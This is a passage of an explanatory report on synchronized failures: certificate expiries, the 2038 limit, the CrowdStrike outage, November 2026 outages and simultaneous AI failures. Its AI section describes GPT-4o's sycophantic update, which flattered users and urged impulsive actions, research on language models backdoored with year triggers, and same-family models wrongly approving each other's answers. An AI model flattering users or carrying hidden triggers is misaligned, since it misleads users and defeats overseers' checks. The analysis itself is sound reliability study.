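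Microsoft was still sending out the new certificates when the first of the old ones expired. In July it blocked the update on some PCs where it was failing, according to *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026). Some older machines may never get the new certificates because their manufacturers no longer support them.

Even so, the expiry dates did not stop these PCs from starting. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) said on 19 October that most PCs would start as usual. Five days later, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported that PCs without the new certificates were still starting.

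Windows PCs that missed the replacement of their Secure Boot certificates lose protection against future attacks. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that they still receive ordinary updates but no new fixes for the software that runs before Windows. This will cause harm only if attackers find new flaws in that software, and the harm will grow as attackers find more. It is unclear how many PCs are affected, and their owners may not notice because everything seems to work.

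The next shared dates could be harder to handle. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some of the certificates PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Monthly updates will prepare most PCs, but some versions of Windows need IT staff to act. A PC that misses the change may be unable to connect to the servers that would normally send the fix.

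### Preparing for 19 January 2038

At 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038, Unix time will reach 2,147,483,647, the highest number a signed 32-bit counter can hold. One second later, such a counter will jump to −2,147,483,648, which programs will read as 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

The lasting fix is to count in 64 bits, which is enough for 292 billion years. Most current operating systems already do this. Linux gained 64-bit time on older 32-bit processors in 2020, and the standard library that many Linux programs use followed in 2021. Even on a new operating system, programmers may have to rebuild a program from its source code and convert any files or databases that store the shorter number. As with four-digit years, programs that exchange dates have to change together.

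Other repairs take less work. A program that treats the counter as never negative will last until February 2106, but it can't handle dates before 1970. Owners could also set a machine's clock back 28 years, as some did for Y2K, because 2010 and 2038 have the same calendar.

The 2038 date has already caused failures in programs that calculate dates far in the future. AOLserver, a program for running websites, set a time limit of one billion seconds on database requests that were meant never to expire. From 13 May 2006, this put their expiry times past the 2038 date, and the software crashed. In March 2022, an Oracle program for controlling access to other software had a similar fault when it set an expiry date 500 million seconds ahead.

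Failures like these give programmers some warning, but a controller that reads only the current time will give none. Every Unix clock also reaches the limit at the same instant. Embedded equipment is the main worry because owners rarely update it and some of what they install today will still be running in 2038.

Much of it should be safe, though, because it doesn't use the date or only measures how long something takes. If a timer starts when the counter stands at 2,147,483,640, the counter will show −2,147,483,636 20 seconds later. The difference is −4,294,967,276, which doesn't fit in 32 bits either, so on most processors the subtraction rolls over too and gives the correct answer, 20. A program that first converts the times into calendar dates would get the wrong answer.

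### What the serious failures have in common

| Case | Shared code | Shared clock | Spread in time | How it fails | Did owners know they depended on it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Some shared parts, many separate programs | Local date | Years | Mostly wrong dates, some stoppages | Mostly, by 1999 | Usually quick |
| Linux, 2012 | Same kernel | UTC | One instant | Programs overload the processor | Rarely | One command per machine |
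| Cloudflare, 2017 | Same program | UTC | One instant | Program crashes | No | Under 7 hours |
| New York, 2019 | Same receiver firmware | GPS | One night | Radio sites lose contact | Had a warning, but didn't act | 11 days |
| Azure, 2012 | Same program | UTC | Hours | New machines fail, healthy servers look broken | No | Over 34 hours for all services |
| Ericsson, 2018 | Two software versions | Expiry date | One instant | Network stops | No | Almost 23 hours at O2 |
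| Chromecast, 2025 | Same certificate | Expiry date | One day | Device refuses to work | No | 8 days, or 11 after a reset |
| Drives, from 2019 | Same firmware | Hours of use | Together in one server, scattered worldwide | Data lost | Only if they saw the notice | Impossible after failure |
| 9 September 1999 | Little | Local date | One day | Date mistaken for a marker | Widely discussed | Little needed |
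| Taiwan, 2011 | Many separate programs | Local date | Years | Wrong year | Mostly | Mostly done in advance |
| Secure Boot, 2026 | Same certificates | Expiry dates | Four months, with harm later | PC works but misses security fixes | Often not | Automatic for most |
| 2038 | Same number format | UTC | Some since 2006, many at one instant | Wrong dates, crashes | Often not, for embedded systems | Under way |

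Systems can share code and a clock without suffering serious harm, as the PCs with Secure Boot certificates did. The clearest difference is how a system responds when the date arrives. Ericsson's software stopped when its certificate expired, while the PCs kept running. Continuing to run is not always safer, though, as the Down's syndrome screening error showed.

Whether owners know about the date in advance probably matters too. O2 could not prepare for a certificate it had never heard of, whereas Taiwan had known about year 100 for more than a decade. But owners also need to know which of their machines have the fault and act on it, which New York did not do despite a year's warning.

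How long a failure lasts depends heavily on whether engineers can repair the machines remotely. Google could do this because the Chromecasts were still online, but New York's crews had to visit their sites. Finding the cause can take as long as delivering the repair. Azure's engineers found it in less than three hours, but O2 and Ericsson spent about half of their outage looking for a fix.

These patterns come from a small, biased sample, because people investigate failures and rarely write about dates that pass quietly. If ten of 1,000 shared dates cause serious failures, and people record nine of those failures but only three of the quiet dates, the failure rate in the records will be 75%, although the true rate is 1%. Sudden stoppages also attract more attention than wrong answers, so they may look more typical of date faults than they are. A fairer study would start by listing the dates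 in advance, such as the expiry date of every certificate in a company's products that expires next year, and then record what happened on each.

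## Can the repair itself cause a mass failure?

A faulty Y2K repair caused the US military's most serious failure of the 2000 rollover. Just after midnight Greenwich Mean Time (7 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Washington), a ground station stopped processing data from some of the country's reconnaissance satellites. Controllers could still command the satellites throughout, but nobody could read the data the satellites were sending.

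The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, put the interruption at two to three hours in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 1 January. Route Fifty's *Defense* (2000) likewise puts the end at roughly 10 p.m. At a second Department of Defense briefing, on 4 January, Hamre said a backup procedure was working by 11:45 p.m., so the outage could have lasted almost five hours.

The backup gave about 50% of normal capacity at first. Staff raised this to about 90% over the next two days, and the full system returned late on Sunday 2 January. Kenneth Bacon, the Department of Defense spokesman, gave these percentages at a briefing on 13 January. According to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, the Chicago Tribune had already reported that the breakdown all but blinded the photo satellites for nearly three days. Bacon denied this but accepted that some information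 was lost.

Programmers had tested each section of the repair separately, and each one passed. Nobody had tested them together, because that would have meant stopping a system that was always in use. On the night, one section turned out to be incompatible with another. The backup procedure relied on the same components, so it could not take over during a test either. A reporter asked whether a planned outage for a full test would have been better than an unplanned one, and Bacon said he couldn't answer. The planned outage probably would have been better, since the department considered the loss of a few hours' data insignificant.

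Hamre said the department had repaired 2,101 critical systems and 4,000 to 5,000 others, and this was the only significant failure. Repairing an important system with a known date fault was therefore almost certainly safer than leaving the fault in place. But one failure in 6,000 or 7,000 repairs is a much higher rate than the final forecast for faults in embedded chips, which was one in 100,000. Needless repairs to simple equipment could therefore have added risk as well as cost.

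### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The satellite repair went into a single system, but when a supplier sends the same repair to millions of computers, one mistake can stop them all. On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

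CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon new detection rules that describe how attackers behave. The update contained two such rules and no new program code.

The fault had been in Falcon since February, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each rule for this feature had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. But one of the July rules required a particular value there, and Falcon crashed Windows when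 it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the fault. Its automated tests used a wildcard in field 21, and its stress test used a rule that matched any value. The program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be available, and Falcon itself did not check the length of the list before reading from it. Four earlier sets of rules had worked in March and April, and the company took this as evidence that the new ones were safe, although none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part.

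The update reached everyone at once because CrowdStrike released detection rules differently from software. It sent new versions of Falcon to its own staff first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that neither precaution applied to detection rules, which the company wanted to deliver fast enough to keep up with attackers. A customer who had delayed every new version could still get the faulty rule within minutes.

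CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, during which it affected an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike advised owners to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi, to give the download a better chance of finishing before the next crash. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, sometimes with a USB drive, and an encrypted disk could also require a recovery key. For a cloud server, staff could move its disk to a healthy server and delete the file there.

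It took ten days to repair nearly all the damage that CrowdStrike had caused in less than an hour and a half. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation.

### More flaws and more fixes

The pressure to release fixes quickly has grown since then, because AI tools have become very good at finding security flaws. *100,000 Bugs And Counting* (Madgula, 2026) reports that the public register of software vulnerabilities had more than 100,000 entries for 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft's monthly updates included 206 security fixes in June, 622 in July, 1,474 in October and 1,094 in November.

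Madgula writes that AI systems now find flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Bank of America reportedly brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had found.

Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the year's recorded flaws, or about 1.4%. Owners can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose, so they can't safely rely on fix on failure, even though they could have left most flaws alone without suffering an attack. The choice also depends partly on the repairs, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Publishing a fix therefore increases the danger for everyone who hasn't installed it, whereas repairing one computer for Y2K did not make the date more dangerous for another.

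Owners also have less time to patch their systems. Madgula cites estimates by Mandiant, Google's security firm, that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018–19, but by 2025 were starting about a week before a fix existed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that companies now have to install a patch the moment it becomes available, and admitted that this is "going to create instability." Lee (2026) quotes him in *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* to argue that the rush to patch caused a series of failures that month.

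### Six days in November

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations had serious computer failures. All of them said that no attack was involved.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause | A security patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services, for about a day | A hidden bug, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity | No sign of one |
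| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications, which stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours | A new router on a faulty fibre-optic line | No |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other banks too | A software bug in hardware on the bank's own premises | Not stated |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its internal classified network, for three days | Patches to the programming language PHP | Yes |
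| 17 November | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update | Not stated |

Microsoft's outage began with a software change to the servers that direct traffic to its e-mail service. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) describes it as a fix. Microsoft began installing the change in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says three conditions then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to these servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled all three together, but a bug made them stop responding.

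*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway were unresponsive at the worst point of the outage. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processing cores.

The air traffic failure started in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was installing a router during a project to replace copper wire with optical fibre. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the technician forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre line had a fault. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. But the contractor, L3Harris,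 blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026), an Associated Press report in JC Post, gives both accounts and includes a computer scientist's suggestion that both sides may be trying to avoid liability.

Officials said technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without any problems. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if each installation had a 1% chance of flooding the network, 68 in a row would go well about half the time. The same report mentions a router in Texas that had problems a few weeks earlier, so the record may not have been as clean as officials said.

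In the explanation quoted in Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026), the bank doesn't say what set off the bug. Apple's explanation is just as brief in Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*.

The cause of the NSA outage is much clearer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up after staff patched them. *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) cites several other sources who gave the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the trouble lasted three days.

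### Did the pressure to patch link these failures?

On 18 November the Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had privately told Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. Other articles quickly repeated the story, including *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), but they rely on the same report and so are not independent evidence. The fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (Crosscheck, 2026) notes that the report depended on three anonymous sources and conflicted with the official explanations. It rated two of the claims unproven and one misleading.

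Six days later, Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, supported the banking part of the story by blaming recent glitches on AI-related security patching, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan should know what happened at his own bank but may not know what happened at JPMorgan Chase. Blaming necessary security work also makes a bank look better than admitting carelessness would.

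The government had reasons to play down any connection between the outages. Parekh quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying, "One has nothing to do with the other." That may be true of their immediate causes, but several organisations could still have made separate mistakes because they were all in a hurry.

The stated causes only partly support this claim. The NSA's failure followed a security patch, and AI probably helped find the flaws. Parekh says it did, although Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote on 18 November that this was still unknown. The claim is plausible for the banks. It doesn't fit air traffic control, where the technician was replacing old wiring, and it hardly fits Microsoft, whose faulty change was three months old. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, claims only that patches for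 AI-found flaws caused some of the failures, and the evidence supports that.

At least four of the five organisations had recently changed a traffic route, a router, a programming language or an internal service. But large organisations change their systems all the time, so this can't explain why so many failed in one week.

Part of the explanation may be that people were paying more attention after two enormous failures in two days, so journalists had good reason to report smaller ones. Parekh's list, for example, includes about 150 flights that United Airlines held on 16 November. Microsoft also released more fixes in October than in November, but this is only weak evidence against the patching theory, since many organisations install fixes weeks after their release. A proper test would compare the number of failures in systems that staff had just patched with the number in similar systems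 that they had not.

### Sending an update to 1% of machines first

Since July 2024, CrowdStrike has used staged rollouts for its detection rules too. It tries each new rule on a small group of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. Customers can also decide when and where to accept new rules.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and sends each update to 1% of them first. If an update crashes every machine it reaches, the company loses 100 machines instead of 10,000.

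A small first stage can miss faults that affect only certain machines. Suppose 100 machines in a fleet of 10,000 get an update first. If the update crashes one machine in 100, the chance that at least one of the first 100 crashes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it crashes one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, but the whole fleet would lose only about ten machines. So a first stage of 1% is most likely to catch the faults that would crash the most machines, as long as the 100 are typical of the rest. If they were all older models, the first stage could miss a fault like Microsoft's, which was worse on newer ones.

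The disadvantage is that the other 9,900 machines have to wait for a security fix, and attackers may break into some of them in the meantime. Suppose that one update in 1,000 would crash every machine, and that the company counts a break-in as ten times as bad as a crash. Without a first stage, each update causes an average of 10 crashes (10,000 ÷ 1,000). With one, the average is 0.1, so the first stage prevents 9.9 crashes per update. Whether this is worth the wait depends on how active the attackers are:

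| Daily chance of a break-in, per unpatched machine | Wait | Crashes prevented | Extra break-ins | Extra break-ins, counted as crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 hours | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 hours | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 hour | 9.9 | 0.4 | 4 |

When attacks are rare, waiting a day is clearly worthwhile. When they are common, waiting a day does ten times as much harm as it prevents, but waits shorter than about 2.4 hours are still worthwhile. Companies under pressure should therefore usually shorten the first stage rather than skip it. A short first stage would very probably have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's faulty rule, because the rule crashed a machine the next time Windows reported any communication between programs.

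The averages make the first stage look less useful than it is. An average of 9.9 crashes per update comes from 999 updates with no crashes and one that stops the whole fleet and overwhelms the repair crew. Break-ins scattered over the year would be much easier to handle, although a self-spreading attack could also hit the whole fleet at once.

All these figures hold only if a bad update causes a visible fault during the wait. Microsoft's faulty change had reached the whole world and run for three months before the conditions that exposed it occurred together, so a first stage of a few hours or days would not have caught it. A staged rollout is no better at finding date faults. If Comalco had installed its smelter program on one computer in January 1996 and on the other 659 in June, all 660 would still have stopped on day 366.

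## Could many AI systems fail together on one shared condition?

Comalco's smelter computers all had the same fault, and day 366 set it off in every one. Few AI systems depend on the date in that way, so a synchronized failure among them would probably need another shared trigger. It could be an outage at a company many of them rely on, an update that reaches every user, a question that misleads many models, or an event their training didn't prepare them for.

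AI services have gone down at the same time on several occasions. Different models often give the same wrong answers, but there is little evidence that they do so at the same moment. There is no recorded case of many AI systems taking the same harmful action at once, or of any AI failure on the scale people feared for Y2K.

### Services that stopped together

On 18 November 2025, people had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude during a Cloudflare outage. The chatbots come from competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, but both relied on Cloudflare. Cloudflare's lookup servers had also failed at the last leap second. The company serves about a fifth of all websites, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025).

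Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in a database's permissions, which made the database write extra entries into a file used to detect automated visitors, doubling the file's size. Cloudflare's systems then copied the file to every machine in the network, and the software there failed because the file exceeded its size limit (Cloudflare, quoted in Willison, 2025). The outage lasted about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The models themselves probably kept working, but a company that paid for both ChatGPT and Claude so that one could back up the other could have lost access to both.

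The outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to explain. ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok were all down at the same time, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* give these times and explanations:

| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | The company's explanation |
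|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 for some services | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | about 14:43 | about 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Anthropic's problem affected Claude's website, its coding tool and the API that other companies use to build products on the model. One fault therefore interrupted many products, and some of their users may not have known they were relying on Claude.

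Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI apologised to other "compute partners" for the Memphis outage (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Three months earlier, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. OpenAI's routing error looks separate, and Xinhua found no confirmation of a common cause.

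A rough calculation supports this reading. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over 90 days. If outages were independent and each lasted an hour, the two services would be down together about once every two and a half years. If Grok was down for 11 hours in the same period, which is a guess, all three would be down together less than once in 300 years. But if Claude and Grok shared a cause, ChatGPT's outage had to coincide with only one other event, which isn't very surprising. Real outages are also more likely at busy times, so overlaps should be somewhat more common than these estimates.

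Failures may also spread when customers move from one service to another. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity went down on the same day. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests put Perplexity over capacity. Some of those requests may have come from people who couldn't use ChatGPT, which would make the outages partly a cascade. A company that plans to switch to a rival model in an emergency should expect many others to switch at the same time.

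### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though it isn't clear how many used the new version or were harmed.

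OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made several other changes. Each change looked good on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery.

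OpenAI also tested the combined version before releasing it. The automated tests gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own published aims.

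Testing the update on a few people first did not help, because OpenAI judged the test partly by users' ratings, and people often like flattery. OpenAI took until Sunday 27 April to decide that the model was misbehaving, whereas a crash would have been obvious within minutes. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

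The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of one change making an AI system's answers worse for many people at once. The update made the model flatter its users, but they did not all get the same wrong answer because the flattery depended on what each person had said.

### Programs that failed on the same tests

A company could protect itself against a bad update by using several models from different developers, provided the models don't share faults. Engineers have tried this with ordinary software in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and the system uses the result most of the programs give.

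The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran each program on a million more and compared the results with those of another version that they had good reason to trust.

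Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and the same Irvine program failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test.

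One shared mistake involved three points in a straight line. The angle at any one of these points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong.

Using separate programs still helped a lot. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, on average. Among three programs picked at random, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on about one test in a million. A vote among three programs was therefore at least 19 times as reliable as a single program, but with independent failures it would have been more than 600 times as reliable.

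The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the same mistakes as others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't simply assume that versions fail independently when lives are at stake. Testing can't establish this independence either when failures have to be extremely rare.

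Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if the same model writes every version, the versions may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the results of two public rankings of language models, HuggingFace and Helm, which both use multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

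| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement that close suggests a shared component, like the Invenco terminals at competing petrol stations, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

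Random choice is a low baseline, however. People who write multiple-choice questions make some of the wrong answers tempting, so human candidates would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case the ranking marks several good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. This makes accurate models look more alike than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. Even if their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, their score is

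(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means they match no more often than chance, and 1 means they always match. The researchers' version of this measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

They applied it to 130 models and two sets of questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the cause is unknown. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and these results come from multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for current models doing longer tasks.

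Similar mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work, because a checker that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. In one test by Goel and colleagues, a large model in the Chinese Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama, even though Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. A checker from the same family can share the faults of the model it checks, just as a backup controller with the same clock can share the faults of the main one.

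### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose that three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a company always goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on the same questions. All three models then get the same 5% of questions wrong. On the other 95%, each model makes independent errors about 5.3% of the time, so the majority is wrong on about 0.8% of them. In total, the majority is wrong on 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8%, of all questions.

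| Number of models | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

With shared errors, adding more models cannot bring the figure below 5%. The effect on unanimous answers is even larger. Three models with independent errors are all wrong on one question in 1,000, but with shared errors they are all wrong on one in 20. A company that checks an answer only when the models disagree would miss all of these errors.

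The one-half is an assumption. The figures from Kim and colleagues can't replace it because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

### Shared mistakes at different times

Every computer's clock reaches midnight even if nobody is using the computer, but a misleading question can cause a model to fail only when somebody asks it. If every model were wrong about the dose of some medicine, their errors would be correlated, but doctors and patients would come across them on different days, so the models would not all fail at once.

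Correlated errors can still do harm. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs and simulated a market of 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random, the figure fell to about 20%. Some of these rejections are not mistakes, since careful recruiters would also agree to reject unsuitable people.

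Many models would go wrong at once only if the same misleading input reached them all at about the same time. That input might be a false news story, a sudden change in market prices, or something an attacker wrote to mislead them.

A real event that nobody expected could have the same effect, because developers train their models on much the same record of the past. The nearest evidence is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible reasons.

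These figures probably make the models look more alike than they are. If two models gave every event a 50% chance, both would miss each one by 50 percentage points in the same direction. Their errors would correlate perfectly, even if the events were unpredictable. The models had also probably seen some of the outcomes in their training data. So the study shows that asking a second model is a poor safeguard against surprises, but not that the models share a particular false belief.

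Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, which offers some protection because two copies can answer the same question differently. Suppose a certain input gives each copy a 30% chance of a wrong answer. If 1,000 copies receive it, about 300 will be wrong, whereas a date fault would stop them all. A user who asks three times and takes the majority answer reduces the risk from 30% to about 22%. But if the chance of a wrong answer is 90%, asking three times raises it to about 97%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers are correlated across models, so asking again or asking another model helps least when a mistake is common.

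Companies also give the same model different instructions, documents and tools, and some keep an older version for a while. A fault in the model's medical advice will never show up in a program that only sorts invoices. Such differences could keep a failure from reaching everyone, as a different software version may have protected Telstra in 2018.

### Planted triggers and harmful actions

Researchers have trained language models to behave differently when the year stated in their instructions changes. Every copy of such a model would have the same trigger, and a test that mentioned only the current year would miss it. But the researchers added the trigger deliberately, while nobody meant Comalco's program to stop on day 366. Their work shows that a malicious developer could add a date trigger to a model, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates such triggers by accident.

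A trigger of either kind could be more dangerous in an AI agent, which can send e-mails, change software or spend money by itself. The outages are almost no help in judging this risk, because an agent that is down can't act. The studies of shared mistakes are more relevant, since an agent acts on its model's conclusions. Limits on what the agent may do, or a person who has to approve its actions, can still stop a wrong conclusion from causing harm. People could likewise ignore GPT-4o's replies urging them to act on impulse.

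It is somewhat reassuring that there is no recorded case of many agents doing the same harmful thing at once. But companies have used agents widely for only a short time, and if the trigger is rare, it was absent for most of that time, so the record is little evidence of what would happen when it occurred.

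## What does repairing a whole fleet in advance teach for AI?

Y2K is a fairly good precedent for the security flaws that AI tools now find in ordinary software faster than owners can patch them. As with Y2K, a huge number of programs need repairs, and programmers generally know how to make them. Y2K is a poor precedent for faults in the AI models themselves, which are harder to fix because developers don't always know what the faults are and can't rely on tests to find them.

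Writers who compare AI with Y2K seldom separate these two problems, and they come to opposite conclusions.

### What writers on AI take from Y2K

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents Y2K as a success to repeat because people saw a disaster coming and coordinated a response in time. It gives their response to Covid in March 2020 "a solid F". Its author hopes that preventing unaligned AGI (AI as capable as people but with aims they did not intend) will go more like Y2K. The post relies heavily on Thomas and repeats some of his weaker examples, including the Swedish reactor and the 15 nuclear shutdowns.

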